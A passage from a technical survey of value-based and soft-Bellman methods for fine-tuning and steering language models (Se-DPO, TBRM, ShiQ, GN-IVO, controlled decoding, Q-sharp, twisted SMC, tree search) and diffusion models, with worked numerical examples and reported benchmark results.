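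Se-DPO still did well on pairwise comparisons. The table lists each DPO score followed by the Se-DPO score. ArmoRM and PairRM are the reward models that labelled the training pairs, and MT-Bench gives answers an absolute score out of 10.

| Model and labels | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, ArmoRM | 40.8 → 50.6 | 36.2 → 43.3 | 8.2 → 6.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, PairRM | 41.7 → 47.2 | 30.4 → 42.6 | 8.0 → 7.4 |
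| Llama-3.2-3B, ArmoRM | 29.6 → 34.2 | 23.2 → 28.8 | 7.9 → 8.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ArmoRM | 40.8 → 44.4 | 26.4 → 29.6 | 8.0 → 7.9 |

Freezing the credits after a short warm-up removed most of the gain on AlpacaEval 2. For the 8-billion-parameter model with ArmoRM labels, the frozen version scored 41.2%, barely above DPO. Se-DPO gave longer answers than DPO, but on the 8-billion-parameter model it kept a large lead after scores were adjusted for length. Zhao and colleagues leave the larger model's lower MT-Bench scores for future work.

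## Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization: a language model's logits as action values

DPO needs two responses to each prompt, because the prompt's unknown value cancels only in the difference between two implicit rewards. But many tasks give each response its own score, as when a program checks the answer to a math problem. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (TBRM), train on such scores one response at a time. TBRM needs the prompt's value, but it computes this value from the language model itself, so it has no critic.

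### The value in the logits

Because adding a constant to all the logits (next-token scores) in a state leaves the probabilities unchanged, the general level of the logits is free to carry other information. TBRM uses it to store the value of the state. It interprets the logits as

β · logit(s,a) = Q(s,a) + β log π_ref(a|s).

As in Blondel and colleagues' recursion, the log of the summed exponentials, here times β, is then the soft value V(s).

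In the two-token example at β = 1, the correct logits after A are log 0.9 + 0 = −0.105 for another A and log 0.1 + 2 = −0.303 for B. The soft value of A is the log of the sum of their exponentials, which is 0.494.

### The squared residual at each token

A model's logits don't satisfy the Bellman equation until training makes them do so. Bellman residual minimisation, which dates from the 1980s and 1990s, reduces the square of the mismatch

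δ(s,a) = Q(s,a) − r(s,a) − V(s′),

summed over the steps in the data. Q-learning also reduces a squared error, but it holds the target r + V(s′) fixed during an update and then moves it. Residual minimisation adjusts both sides together. It therefore descends a single fixed loss and avoids the runaway values of bootstrapped Q-learning.

However, random transitions bias the learned values. Suppose a gamble leads with equal probability to a state that gives a reward of 2 or to one that gives 0. The correct values are 2 and 0 for these states and 1 for the gamble. With these values, the gamble's residual is −1 when the reward is 2 and +1 when it is 0. The program can lower the loss by moving the two states' values closer together, and the minimum is at 1.5 and 0.5, however much data it has. An unbiased version needs two independent next states from the same state and action, which recorded experience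 rarely contains. Researchers call this the double-sampling problem. It doesn't arise in ordinary text generation, where transitions are deterministic.

Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues explain in *ShiQ* (2025) that training with the per-token loss is slow when the reward comes only at the end of the response. If the model stored each logit separately, each update would move the reward back one token, as in one-step Q-learning, and the reward would take 2,000 updates to reach the first token of a 2,000-token response.

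### One residual for the whole response

TBRM adds up the residuals along a response before squaring. Since log π(a|s) = logit(s,a) − V(s)/β, the action value Q(s,a) equals V(s) + β log[π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)], and each residual is

δ(s,a) = V(s) − V(s′) + β log[π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] − r(s,a).

In the sum, the intermediate values telescope. Dividing by β and squaring leaves the loss for a response y to a prompt x:

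( V(x)/β + log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − r(x,y)/β )².

For the optimal policy in the two-token example at β = 1, the residual of AB is 0.779 + 1.221 − 2 = 0, and the residuals of the other three outputs are also zero. Conversely, if the loss is zero for every possible response, then π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp((r(x,y) − V(x))/β), which is the tilted distribution.

Errors in the intermediate values don't change the trajectory loss. Suppose the model assigns the text A a value of 5 instead of 0.494, while the start value and the probabilities stay correct. The residuals of the two tokens in AB are then −4.506 and +4.506. They sum to zero, so the trajectory loss is still zero, while the per-token loss would be 40.6. This doesn't harm the policy, but it means value no longer passes from one step to the next. Every token in a response gets the same weight in the update, as in GRPO, and the model learns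 which token mattered only from differences between responses that share a beginning.

The loss doesn't depend on who wrote the response, so TBRM can train on old or human-written data without PPO's probability ratios and clipping. Yuan and colleagues hardly used this ability in their experiments, because at each step they sampled new responses from the current model and made one update. With fresh samples, the average update to the token probabilities equals the policy gradient for the penalised reward, up to a constant factor. V(x) acts as a baseline, which the loss also adjusts. So on fresh data, this "value-based" method differs less from a policy-gradient method than the names suggest.

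### Path consistency and trajectory balance

Ofir Nachum and colleagues had published a more general form of the equation in 2017, under the name path consistency. It applies to any stretch of a trajectory, from a state s_m to a later state s_n:

V(s_m) − V(s_n) + Σ β log(π/π_ref) − Σ r = 0,

with both sums over the steps in between. (The 2017 paper used an entropy bonus instead of a penalty relative to a reference model.) A stretch of one token gives the per-token residual, and a stretch covering the whole response gives TBRM's. Path consistency learning trains a policy and a separate value function on many stretches, so intermediate values still matter there.

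Researchers on generative flow networks arrived at the same loss from a different problem. Such a network builds an object, for example a molecule, piece by piece, and should produce each finished object x with probability proportional to a given score R(x). Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, found that earlier losses, which resemble temporal-difference learning, pass credit slowly along long sequences. Their trajectory-balance loss instead squares

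log Z + Σ log P_F − log R(x) − Σ log P_B,

where P_F is the probability of each building step, P_B is the probability of each step in reverse, and Z is a learned normalising constant. For text, set R = π_ref exp(r/β) and Z = exp(V(x)/β). Each text has only one predecessor, so P_B is always 1 and its term vanishes. What remains is TBRM's residual.

The reverse probabilities matter when several routes lead to the same object. Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2024), in *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments*, give an example with three molecules, one of which the program can build in two orders. The soft Bellman equation alone gives that molecule twice its proper weight, and including the reverse probabilities P_B in the reward corrects this. The paper proves that, with the corrected reward, path consistency and the version of trajectory balance for partial trajectories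 are equivalent. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) states that one loss is α² times the other, where α is the weight of the entropy bonus.

The flow-network literature also describes the drawbacks of using whole trajectories. *Distributional GFlowNets with Quantile Flows* (2023) classifies trajectory balance as a Monte Carlo method and warns of its large variance. According to *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training* (2026), a few high-reward trajectories can dominate the updates. Training then keeps reinforcing the beginnings these trajectories share, and the network's outputs become less diverse.

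### What the convergence theorem requires

Yuan and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the learned policy's penalised reward falls short of the optimum by at most

√( H · C · (β²ε + H² d/n) ),

ignoring constants and logarithms. Here H is the length of the responses, n is their number, d is the number of parameters, and ε is the distance of the training loss from its minimum. C measures how well the data cover the texts that any policy in the model class might write. The theorem assumes that transitions are deterministic, that the logits are bounded and vary smoothly with the parameters, and that some setting of the parameters gives exactly the optimal action values. This last condition is called realisability.

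In the two-token example, data from the reference model give C = 20, because a policy that always writes AB produces an output that has a probability of only 0.05 under the reference model. The main technical advance is that C depends on how often the data include each state and action, rather than each whole trajectory. This is a large improvement in a game like chess, where many trajectories pass through the same position. It makes no difference in text, because the last state and the last token together contain the whole response. If a policy always writes one particular 100-token response, and the data source picks each of those tokens with probability one half, C is at least 2¹⁰⁰.

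The bound is also far too loose to predict how much data a real model needs. With 7 billion parameters and 2,048-token responses, H³d is about 6 × 10¹⁹, and n would have to exceed that before the bound fell below 1. The theorem is useful mainly because it shows that the trajectory loss has the right solution even when other policies generated the data.

### Results on mathematics

Yuan and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Math models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on about 17,400 mathematics problems. They set β to 0.002, so raising the chance of a correct answer from 10% to certainty would add a penalty of only 0.002 × log 10, or about 0.005, for moving away from the reference model. The table shows accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter model, with the average taken over six benchmarks.

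| Method | Responses per prompt | AIME 2024 (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 10.6 | 25.8 |
| PPO | 1 | 25.4 | 41.9 |
| TBRM | 1 | 24.1 | 42.9 |
| GRPO | 4 | 28.9 | 44.1 |
| TBRM | 4 | 30.5 | 45.4 |

With four responses per prompt, TBRM beat GRPO by an average of 1.3 points using about the same resources. Its 1.6-point lead on AIME 2024 is about half of one problem on the 30-problem exam. With one response per prompt, TBRM took 22.5% less training time than PPO and used 33% less memory, mainly because it has no critic. It was also 3.1 times as fast as GRPO with four responses, but scored about 1.3 points lower. The savings and the best accuracy come from different settings. TBRM matches the standard methods with fewer components, but leads this small could easily change with the batch size or random seed.

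Li (2026), in *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning*, tested TBRM on Countdown, a game in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Li adjusted each response's residual by subtracting the average residual of the other responses to the same prompt, which cancels V(x), and kept a small weight on the original loss. This raised the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts from 74% to 84%, but the share solved in one attempt rose only from 55% to 56%. Supervised fine-tuning alone had reached 76% with 16 attempts. Li's paper seems to be the only follow-up so far, and no published tests of TBRM appear to use models larger than 7 billion parameters.

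### Three related designs

Other teams also train without a critic but treat the values of unfinished texts differently.

| Method | What the loss compares | Value of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| TBRM | One residual per response | From the first token's logits |
| ShiQ | One residual per token, each reaching to the end | From the logits, relative to the reference model's |
| Soft Policy Optimization | The final value with the reward | From 800 samples taken before training |
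| GN-IVO | Unfinished texts within a group | Cancels within the group |

ShiQ is the only one of the four that minimises a residual at every token. For each position t, it subtracts the remaining penalty and the value of the text at t from the remaining reward, then squares the result. The reward therefore reaches every token in the first update. The values at later positions also have to be right, so the general level of the logits serves as a built-in critic throughout the response.

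Clavier and colleagues also noticed that a loss based on raw logits would change the model even if every reward were zero and the reference model were already optimal, because the logits of a pretrained model have an arbitrary level. ShiQ subtracts the reference model's values from those of the model being trained, a form of potential-based shaping that makes the initial loss zero in this case.

On chat data, a 7-billion-parameter ShiQ model earned about as much reward as a method that trains on pairs of scored responses, and more than DPO did. It did better than both on BFCL-V3, a benchmark of function calls over several turns, where it could use a separate reward for each turn. In a small grid world with 4 points at an intermediate square and 3 at the goal, only ShiQ consistently collected both rewards. In these two tests, ShiQ used information about where rewards occurred that the other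 methods did not. All the language-model experiments used fixed data, and none included PPO or GRPO.

*Soft Policy Optimization* (Cohen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the value of an unfinished text as the estimated value of the prompt plus β log(π/π_ref) for the tokens so far. This makes every intermediate residual zero for any policy. For instance, if the policy in the two-token example is still the reference model, the text A gets the same value as the prompt, 0.779. This is consistent with the Bellman equation at every step before the last, but the true soft value of A is 0.494, and only the comparison with the final reward can reveal the error.

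The estimate of the prompt's value is unreliable on hard problems. Cohen and colleagues used a reward of 0 for success and −1 for failure, with β at about 0.087. If the reference model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, the correct soft value is −0.60. But there is a 45% chance that 800 samples contain no success, which makes the estimate −1.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on programming problems and tested old data more thoroughly than Yuan and colleagues did. In one run, half the data came from earlier runs, a larger model and people. This run beat PPO at solving a problem at least once in ten attempts, and did better than a run with only new data. With one attempt, however, PPO solved 8.4% of problems and the mixed-data run solved 6.3%. Copying the model between machines less often sped up training by 85%.

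In a smaller experiment, Cohen and colleagues took correct solutions, estimated the chance of success at important tokens by completing the text ten times from each, and trained the model's values towards these estimates. This improved performance significantly, but training on the same extra completions with only the final rewards did not. Intermediate values can therefore help when they come from new measurements, even though intermediate residuals computed from the policy itself are always zero.

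Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Normalized Implicit Value Optimization for Language Models*, a paper at the ICLR conference, call their method GN-IVO. It uses the telescoping sum up to an intermediate point:

π*(prefix|x) / π_ref(prefix|x) = exp( (V(prefix) − V(x)) / β ).

GN-IVO samples several responses to a prompt and cuts them all at the same random point. It then normalizes the ratios on the left to sum to 1 across the group, does the same with exp(r/β) for the finished responses, and trains the model so that the two sets of values match. V(x) is the same for the whole group, so it cancels, as it does for a pair of responses in DPO.

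Choi and colleagues prove that this gives the right values up to a constant if each response is weighted by exp(r/β). For stability, their program divides the weights by the group's total, which the proof doesn't cover. In the two-token example at β = 1, with groups of two and training on first tokens alone, this division would lower the probability of starting with A from the correct 37.6% to 31.5%. The program also replaces the reference model with the current policy after every iteration, so no fixed model limits how far the policy can move in the long run.

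Choi and colleagues also trained a version that compares only whole responses, to isolate the effect of the prefixes. On a chat task with Llama-3.2-3B, the full method earned a reward of 3.37, the whole-response version 2.56 and GRPO 2.01. The full method beat the whole-response version in five of six combinations of model and task. They reported the best of three runs for each. In mathematics, a step was a whole line of reasoning. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GN-IVO solved 30.0% of AIME 2024 problems and GRPO solved 26.6%, a difference of one problem.

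### When states recur

Backups help less in text than in chess, partly because no two responses lead to the same state. Different responses can lead to the same state if a program ignores the wording and keeps only the facts a decision depends on. Vatsa and Eiers (2026) do this in *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents* for agents with a limited set of moves, and call the result a Bellman language model.

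One of their agents helps customers whose phones don't work, and can ask them to run up to 14 checks. There are about 237 billion ordered sequences of these checks, counting incomplete ones, but only 16,384 possible sets of completed checks. Vatsa and Eiers use a still smaller state, which records the kind of problem, whether it persists, anything that blocks a repair, and the next check on a fixed list. Simple rules extract these facts from each message, and counts from past conversations give the probability of each outcome.

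The program can then run ordinary value iteration, because it knows the transition probabilities and can visit every state. The backup averages explicitly over customers' random replies, so the double-sampling problem doesn't arise. A controller carries out the resulting decisions and calls the language model only when no rule applies. Merging conversations into one state loses information, but if the merged conversations differ by at most ε in the best achievable cost after any move, the resulting increase in cost is at most 2ε per decision.

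On the telecom tasks of the benchmark τ²-bench, Qwen3.8-27B solved 29% alone and 96% with the controller, which cut its model calls by 93%. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 96% alone. With the controller, it solved two more tasks and made about 98% fewer calls.

The Bellman equation accounts for only part of the gains. In telecom, the solver only sorted the checks within each stage of the troubleshooting guide by the chance of finding a fault per customer turn. Vatsa and Eiers report that almost any order works as long as the agent makes every check. Most of the gain in telecom came from carrying out a fixed list reliably. Language models also played the customers, and they may vary less than real customers do. Planning mattered more in a stock-ordering benchmark, where the solved policy beat every published method without using a language model. The approach did little to help agents repair the SymPy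 software library, because most of that work is writing code and few of the agent's decisions recur in a form that a program can solve in advance.

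## Controlled decoding: steering a fixed language model with a value function

DPO and TBRM store values in the language model's own weights. A developer can also leave the model unchanged and train a second network to estimate the value of unfinished texts. At each step, the program multiplies the model's probability for every candidate token by an exponential of the value of the resulting text, and rescales the products to sum to 1:

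π(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s) exp(V(s′)/β).

When the reward comes only at the end and V is the soft value, the steered model is the optimal policy under the penalty. Steering makes each answer take more computation to generate, so the natural comparison is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n complete answers and a scorer picks one.

### Training the value network

In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) define the value of a text as the average reward when the reference model finishes it. They train the network in two ways. The first, CD-FUDGE, follows a 2021 method by Yang and Klein. The reference model writes a complete response, and the network learns to predict the response's reward from every prefix. In the two-token example, the target for the text A is 0 90% of the time and 2 the other 10%, so the targets average to the correct value of 0.2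 even though none of them equals it.

The second method, CD-Q, uses the Bellman equation for a fixed policy. Its target for an unfinished text is

Σ_a π_ref(a|s) V(s′).

Once the network has learned the values of AA and AB, the target for A is always 0.2. The training texts can come from any source, because the sum uses the reference model's probabilities rather than the token that followed in the text. But the targets now contain the network's own estimates, so training on texts from a source other than the reference model gives CD-Q all three elements of the deadly triad.

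The program can apply the values token by token or block by block. In the blockwise version, it samples K continuations of, say, 32 tokens from the reference model, keeps the one with the highest value, and repeats. This generates about as many tokens as best-of-K, but a user sees the first words after one block instead of waiting for K full responses.

The experiments used PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model. When the reward was the length of the response, choosing among 6 blocks gave about the same length and KL divergence as best-of-50. For helpful and harmless dialogue, tokenwise steering hardly helped. Blockwise steering helped substantially but fell short of best-of-K, as it also did for summaries. The value network matched human preferences on 63% of test pairs, compared with 71% for the reward model it learned from. But without retraining, it steered two larger PaLM 2 models about as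 well as best-of-K.

### Mean values and soft values

Controlled Decoding uses the mean reward in a formula that requires the soft value. In the two-token example, this changes the probability that the first token is A.

| | Value after A | Value after B | Probability of A first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean value, β = 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.310 |
| Soft value, β = 1 | 0.494 | 1 | 0.376 |
| Mean value, β = 0.25 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.039 |
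| Soft value, β = 0.25 | 1.425 | 1 | 0.846 |

At β = 0.25, the steered model would almost always follow A with B, but the mean values are calculated as if the reference model wrote the second token. The program therefore almost never starts with A, and its average reward is 1.04 instead of 1.84. Subtracting the penalty leaves 0.88 instead of 1.29.

Mudgal and colleagues prove that their rule is optimal for an objective in which the program steers only the current token and the reference model generates everything after it. They acknowledge that this formulation is more restrictive than the one behind RLHF. It amounts to one round of policy iteration, with a penalty, starting from the reference model.

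When β is large, the soft value is roughly the mean reward plus the variance of the reward divided by 2β. The variance is 0.36 after A and 0 after B, so the mean is too low for A and exact for B. The error is largest for partial texts whose continuations usually score low but occasionally score very high, and it grows as β shrinks.

### Q♯: learning the distribution of rewards

Because transitions in text are deterministic, the soft value has a form without recursion:

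V(s) = β log E[exp(R/β)],

where R is the final reward when the reference model finishes the text s. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, train a network to predict the whole distribution of R and then compute the soft value from it. After A, the distribution is 0 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1. The same prediction gives 0.494 at β = 1 and 1.425 at β = 0.25, so a user can change β without retraining.

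Training uses supervised learning on observed rewards, without bootstrapping. From the second round on, the model steered by the network writes the beginning of each response up to a random point, and the reference model finishes it. The network thus learns about the texts that steering leads to, while the quantity it predicts stays the same.

For a mathematics problem with a reward of 1 or 0, the reward distribution is determined by a single number p, the chance that the reference model reaches the right answer. The soft value is then β log(1 − p + p e^(1/β)), and the mean value is p. Mean values favor the better token too strongly when success is likely and too weakly when it is rare. If β = 0.1 and two candidate tokens have success chances of 0.9 and 0.6, mean values multiply the odds of the first token against the second by 20, while soft values multiply them by 1.5. If the chances are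 0.02 and 0.01, the factors are 1.1 and 2.0.

This fits the measured divergences. Zhou and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter network to steer 8-billion-parameter Llama models on GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). Each accuracy is based on a single answer per problem.

| | Unsteered (%) | Mean values (%) | Q♯ (%) | KL, mean values | KL, Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
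| Llama 3, GSM8K | 69.1 | 77.8 | 78.4 | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 43.9 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 26.8 | 8.69 |

The soft value mainly keeps the steered model closer to the original model, and it improves accuracy only slightly. A network of the same size also raised the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on MATH from 60.6% to 63.1%.

Best-of-8 sampling did considerably better than steering a single answer, but it required generating eight answers. With the Q♯ network used to select the best answer, it reached 85.9% on GSM8K and 54.0% on MATH without any steering. When all eight answers were also steered, the figures were 86.0% and 54.0%. On these problems, the network helped more when used to select among finished answers than when used to steer generation.

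Steering had a clearer benefit on the star-graph task, which Bachmann and Nagarajan designed to expose short-sighted training. Several paths lead out from a central point, and the model must write the one that ends at a given goal. Next-token training teaches the model to pick a path at random and follow it. Q♯ raised accuracy to nearly 100%, while the fine-tuning methods REINFORCE and a variant of DPO did no better than guessing, and DPO itself fell to zero. Steering with mean values worked about as well as Q♯ here, so the gain came from the separate value network and not from the soft value.

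Zhou and colleagues prove that the steered policy approaches the optimum if the network can represent the true distribution. Their bound contains a term of the form exp((V_max − Q)/β), where V_max is the highest possible reward and Q is the text's value. At β = 0.1, this term is about 22,000 for a text whose value is 1 below the maximum. Soft values are still hard to estimate from rare successes, even without bootstrapping.

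### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

Even a network trained for the right quantity makes errors, and steering with its values passes them straight into the text. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, correct these errors by generating many texts together. Their "twist" is the exponentiated value exp(V/β). In the simplest version, each round has three steps:

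1. The reference model adds one token to every partial text.
2. Each text receives the weight exp((V(s′) − V(s))/β). At the last token, the actual reward replaces V(s′).
3. The program draws a new population from the old one in proportion to the weights, so promising texts multiply and poor ones disappear. After the last token, it uses the weights to choose its output.

Without redrawing, multiplying the weights along a text cancels the network's intermediate values and leaves exp(r/β) times a constant. Weighting complete texts by this product gives the tilted distribution. Redrawing midway preserves this on average.

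Suppose we weight a very large population of texts using the mean values from the two-token example at β = 1, with the value of the empty text set to 0. Half the texts start with A. The first weights are e^0.2 = 1.22 for A and e¹ = 2.72 for B, so after redrawing only 31% start with A, the same wrong share as before. The second weights are 0.82 for AA, 6.05 for AB, and 1 for BA and BB. The average second weight for texts that start with A is 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 6.05 = 1.34, which raises their share to 37.6%, the exact answer.

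In a small population, the first redrawing may eliminate every text that starts with A, and later weights cannot restore them. At β = 0.25, this happens 67% of the time if five of ten texts start with A.

The program can also take its tokens from the steered model and adjust the weights accordingly. Zhao and colleagues compared this with taking tokens from the reference model. They used a small model to generate stories so toxic that plain sampling can take hundreds of thousands of attempts to find one. With tokens from the reference model, applying weights only at the end generally found no such story in up to 2,048 attempts, while redrawing eventually produced nearly exact samples. Taking tokens from the steered model required far fewer texts, and redrawing then made no difference. Redrawing therefore matters most when the steering is poor or absent.

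The average of the weights also gives an unbiased estimate of Z, the constant that normalises the tilted distribution. With at least one exact sample from that distribution, Zhao and colleagues can bound log Z from both sides and measure how far any fine-tuned model is from its theoretical optimum. On toxic stories, the divergence from the tilted distribution to the model was 1.32 for PPO, 1.42 for steering with values learned from a soft Bellman loss, and 1.07 for steering with values learned from a contrastive loss. The contrastive loss raises the values of texts from the tilted distribution and lowers those of texts the network currently makes likely. On one-star reviews, the figures were 0.87, 0.81 and 0.47, in the same order. PPO had the lowest divergence on the stories when it was measured in the other direction, as expected, because PPO minimises the divergence in that direction.

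### AlphaZero-style search over text

Tree search can look further ahead than steering, which considers only the next token or block, and can revise its estimates during the search. *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2023) keeps the tree manageable by having the language model propose a few candidate sentences, or at most 50 candidate tokens, at each node. A network trained on the outcomes of sampled answers estimates the values, and the search proceeds as in AlphaZero.

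They also compared the search with sampling that used a similar amount of compute. The sampling baseline generated several answers and used a reward model to weight a vote among them or, in chess, to pick the best one. Numbers in brackets are the average number of tokens generated per problem.

| Task | Tree search | Sampling with a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 51.9% (561) | 52.3% (500) |
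| Game of 24 | 63.3% (412) | 50.6% (684) |
| Logic puzzles | 99.4% (190) | 83.2% (273) |
| Chess endgames | 96.9% (797) | 73.8% (782) |

A single answer without search scored 41.4% on the GSM8K word problems, and search would have looked very effective if compared only with that. When both methods use the same amount of computation, search has no advantage on these problems. It still has an advantage on the other three tasks, which, like board games, have short, well-defined moves.

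Feng and colleagues also tried one round of AlphaZero's training loop. Fine-tuning the model on successful searches raised its GSM8K accuracy without search to 47.9%. Fine-tuning on ordinary samples selected for correctness gave 47.5%, so search produced hardly better training data than sampling did.

PPO trains a critic to score unfinished texts, and developers normally delete it after training. In *Don't throw away your value model!*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) kept the critic and used it to guide a search, running 50 simulations before every token. When asked to continue negative passages in a positive tone, the PPO model succeeded 52% of the time alone and 87% with search. Best-of-50 sampling succeeded only 51% of the time, but this understates what best-of-n can do, because the critic also chose among the finished texts. About half of all samples succeeded, so a competent judge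 would usually have found a good one among 50. The running times also differed, since by a simple estimate search takes 100 times as long as writing one text, although reusing parts of the tree reduces this. On a chatbot task, search raised the average reward only from 1.72 to 1.75.

### DeepSeek's failed attempt

DeepSeek tried to train a reasoning model in the way AlphaZero was trained. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's report on that model, DeepSeek had the model split answers into parts, searched over the parts with a pretrained value network, and trained both the model and the value network on the results. It gave up because text has exponentially more continuations than chess and a value network precise enough to guide each step was hard to train, so the model did not keep improving from its own searches. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a study of how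 research ideas develop, adds that limiting the branches at each node can leave the search stuck in a local optimum. It also dates the attempt to an early stage of the project.

The negative result concerns search during training, and DeepSeek's report says that search can still improve answers from a finished model with a pretrained value network. *DeepSearch* (2025) does use search during reinforcement learning, with steps of 256 tokens, so that a 16,384-token answer is at most about 64 steps deep. In its experiments, longer steps made the tree narrower and less likely to contain a correct solution.

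### Search with finished models since 2025

The evidence on steering finished models varies with the value network used. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 23 mathematics datasets. A process reward model (PRM), which scores individual reasoning steps, guided the tree search.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Tokens generated (millions) |
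|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 72.7 | 82 |
| Beam search | 71.9 | 210 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2 | 894 |

Tree search used eleven times as many tokens as best-of-8 but had a lower average score. One dataset, on which tree search scored 32% and best-of-8 scored 74%, accounts for the difference. On the other 22, tree search averaged 73.0% and best-of-8 averaged 72.6%, a small gain for so much extra computation. The step scores' correlation with the correctness of the answer was about 0.5 near the last step but only 0.37 ten steps earlier, and beam search has to rely on these less informative early scores. The Monte Carlo tree search avoided them by finishing each answer and backing up only its final score, and it had the best average rank of the tree-search methods.

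*Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) got a better result by training a value network specifically for long reasoning. The researchers took solutions written by four models, cut them off at random points, and had a 1.5-billion-parameter model finish them. They then trained the network on 2.5 million of these outcomes to predict whether the finished answer would be correct. At each step, the search compares two continuations of 4,096 tokens and keeps the one with the higher predicted value. It ends with a vote among the finished answers, weighted by value. Scoring adds less than 1% to the computation needed for generation, because the network runs only once per block.

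With 256 generations per problem and a simple majority vote, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 39.7% on four high-school competitions. Weighting each vote by the value of the finished answer raised the average to 43.2%, and adding the search raised it to 45.7%, so more than half of the gain came from the weighting. With a 14-billion-parameter model and 64 generations, the search beat a simple majority vote by only 1.4 points.

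Wang and colleagues also ran their search with the Qwen reward model that Cinquin and colleagues had used. The search scored 40.2%, against 39.8% for a vote weighted by that model without search. With the network trained on long reasoning, search added 2.5 points, which suggests that the earlier failure was due more to the Qwen scorer than to search. Their search is much shallower than AlphaZero's, with about four choices in a 16,000-token answer. The program never backs up values from later texts to earlier ones, and relies instead on a network that has learned the average outcome directly.

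## Diffusion models: the same recursion over denoising steps

Stable Diffusion and many other image generators are diffusion models. A diffusion model starts with random noise the size of the whole image and removes a little of it at each step, whereas a language model builds a text piece by piece. Developers fine-tune diffusion models for rewards such as beauty or agreement with the prompt, again aiming for the tilted distribution. The soft Bellman equation carries over almost unchanged, but the random start causes an error that doesn't arise in text.

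### From noise to an image

Developers train a diffusion model by mixing real images with varying amounts of Gaussian noise and having a network learn to predict the noise in each mixture. To generate an image, the program draws pure noise x₀, uses the network to compute a slightly cleaner version x₁, and repeats this step until it reaches the finished image x_T. Many papers number the steps in the opposite direction. In text-to-image models, the network also receives the prompt.

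Each step has the form

x_{t+1} = m(x_t, t) + σ_t ε,

where the network determines the mean m, and ε is fresh Gaussian noise. The developer chooses σ_t. The original sampler, DDPM, adds noise at every step. A later one, DDIM, usually sets σ_t to zero, as do flow-matching models, a closely related type. The starting noise then determines the image completely. The formula for m changes with σ_t, so in theory the images have the same distribution either way.

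### Denoising as a decision process

Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, a tutorial, describe denoising as a Markov decision process. The state is the current noisy image and the step number, and the action is the next, less noisy image. The policy is the Gaussian distribution around m, and the reward r(x_T) comes with the finished image. The next state is simply the action, so transitions are deterministic, as in text. With the pretrained model as the reference, the soft Bellman equation is

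V(x_t) = β log E[exp(V(x_{t+1})/β)], with V(x_T) = r(x_T),

where the expectation is over the reference model's next step. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each next image by exp((V(x_{t+1}) − V(x_t))/β). Substituting the equation into itself gives V(x_t) = β log E[exp(r(x_T)/β)], the same form without recursion that Q♯ uses for text. If a half-finished image is equally likely to become image a, with a reward of 2, or image b, with a reward of 0, its soft value at β = 1 is 1.43.

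The KL penalty is easier to compute than for text, because the KL divergence between two Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ_t is ‖difference of means‖²/(2σ_t²), which requires no sum over a vocabulary. The probability of a finished image is harder to compute, because many denoising paths lead to the same image and their probabilities would all have to be added.

### The equation in continuous time

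Theorists often let the steps become infinitely short. Over a short time h, the reference model moves x by f(x,t)h and adds Gaussian noise with variance σ²h. With z = exp(V/β), the soft Bellman equation is z(x,t) = E[z(x′, t+h)]. Expanding the right-hand side to first order in h and cancelling z(x,t) leaves

∂z/∂t + f·∇z + (σ²/2)∇²z = 0,

which is linear, like Todorov's equation for discrete steps. Replacing z by exp(V/β) gives

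∂V/∂t + f·∇V + (σ²/2)∇²V + (σ²/2β)‖∇V‖² = 0, with V = r at the end.

This is the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, the continuous-time form of Bellman's equation. The second and third terms describe how V changes as the reference model moves x and spreads it out. The last term is the net gain from steering. *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) derives the same equations in the opposite order, starting from a maximum over all corrections to f. The best correction is σ²∇V/β, which pushes the noisy image in the direction that increases its value fastest.

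For example, suppose that x is a single number that starts at 0 and moves at random for one unit of time, with f = 0 and σ = 1, and that the reward is its final value. The solution is V(x,t) = x + (1−t)/(2β), so the best correction is the constant 1/β. At β = 0.5, this correction raises the average reward from 0 to 2, and subtracting the penalty of 1 gives V(0,0) = 1.

The gradient is enough because V is nearly linear over a very short step, and multiplying a Gaussian by the exponential of a linear function moves its centre without changing its shape. In text, by contrast, steering requires a value for every candidate token. *Stochastic Control for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models* (2024) finds that the optimal control and the Bellman equation have the same form in discrete and continuous time. But in continuous time, the value function may not be smooth enough to have the derivatives in the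 equation. *Fine-tuning of diffusion models via stochastic control* (2024) therefore favours a weaker kind of solution called a viscosity solution.

### The value of the starting noise

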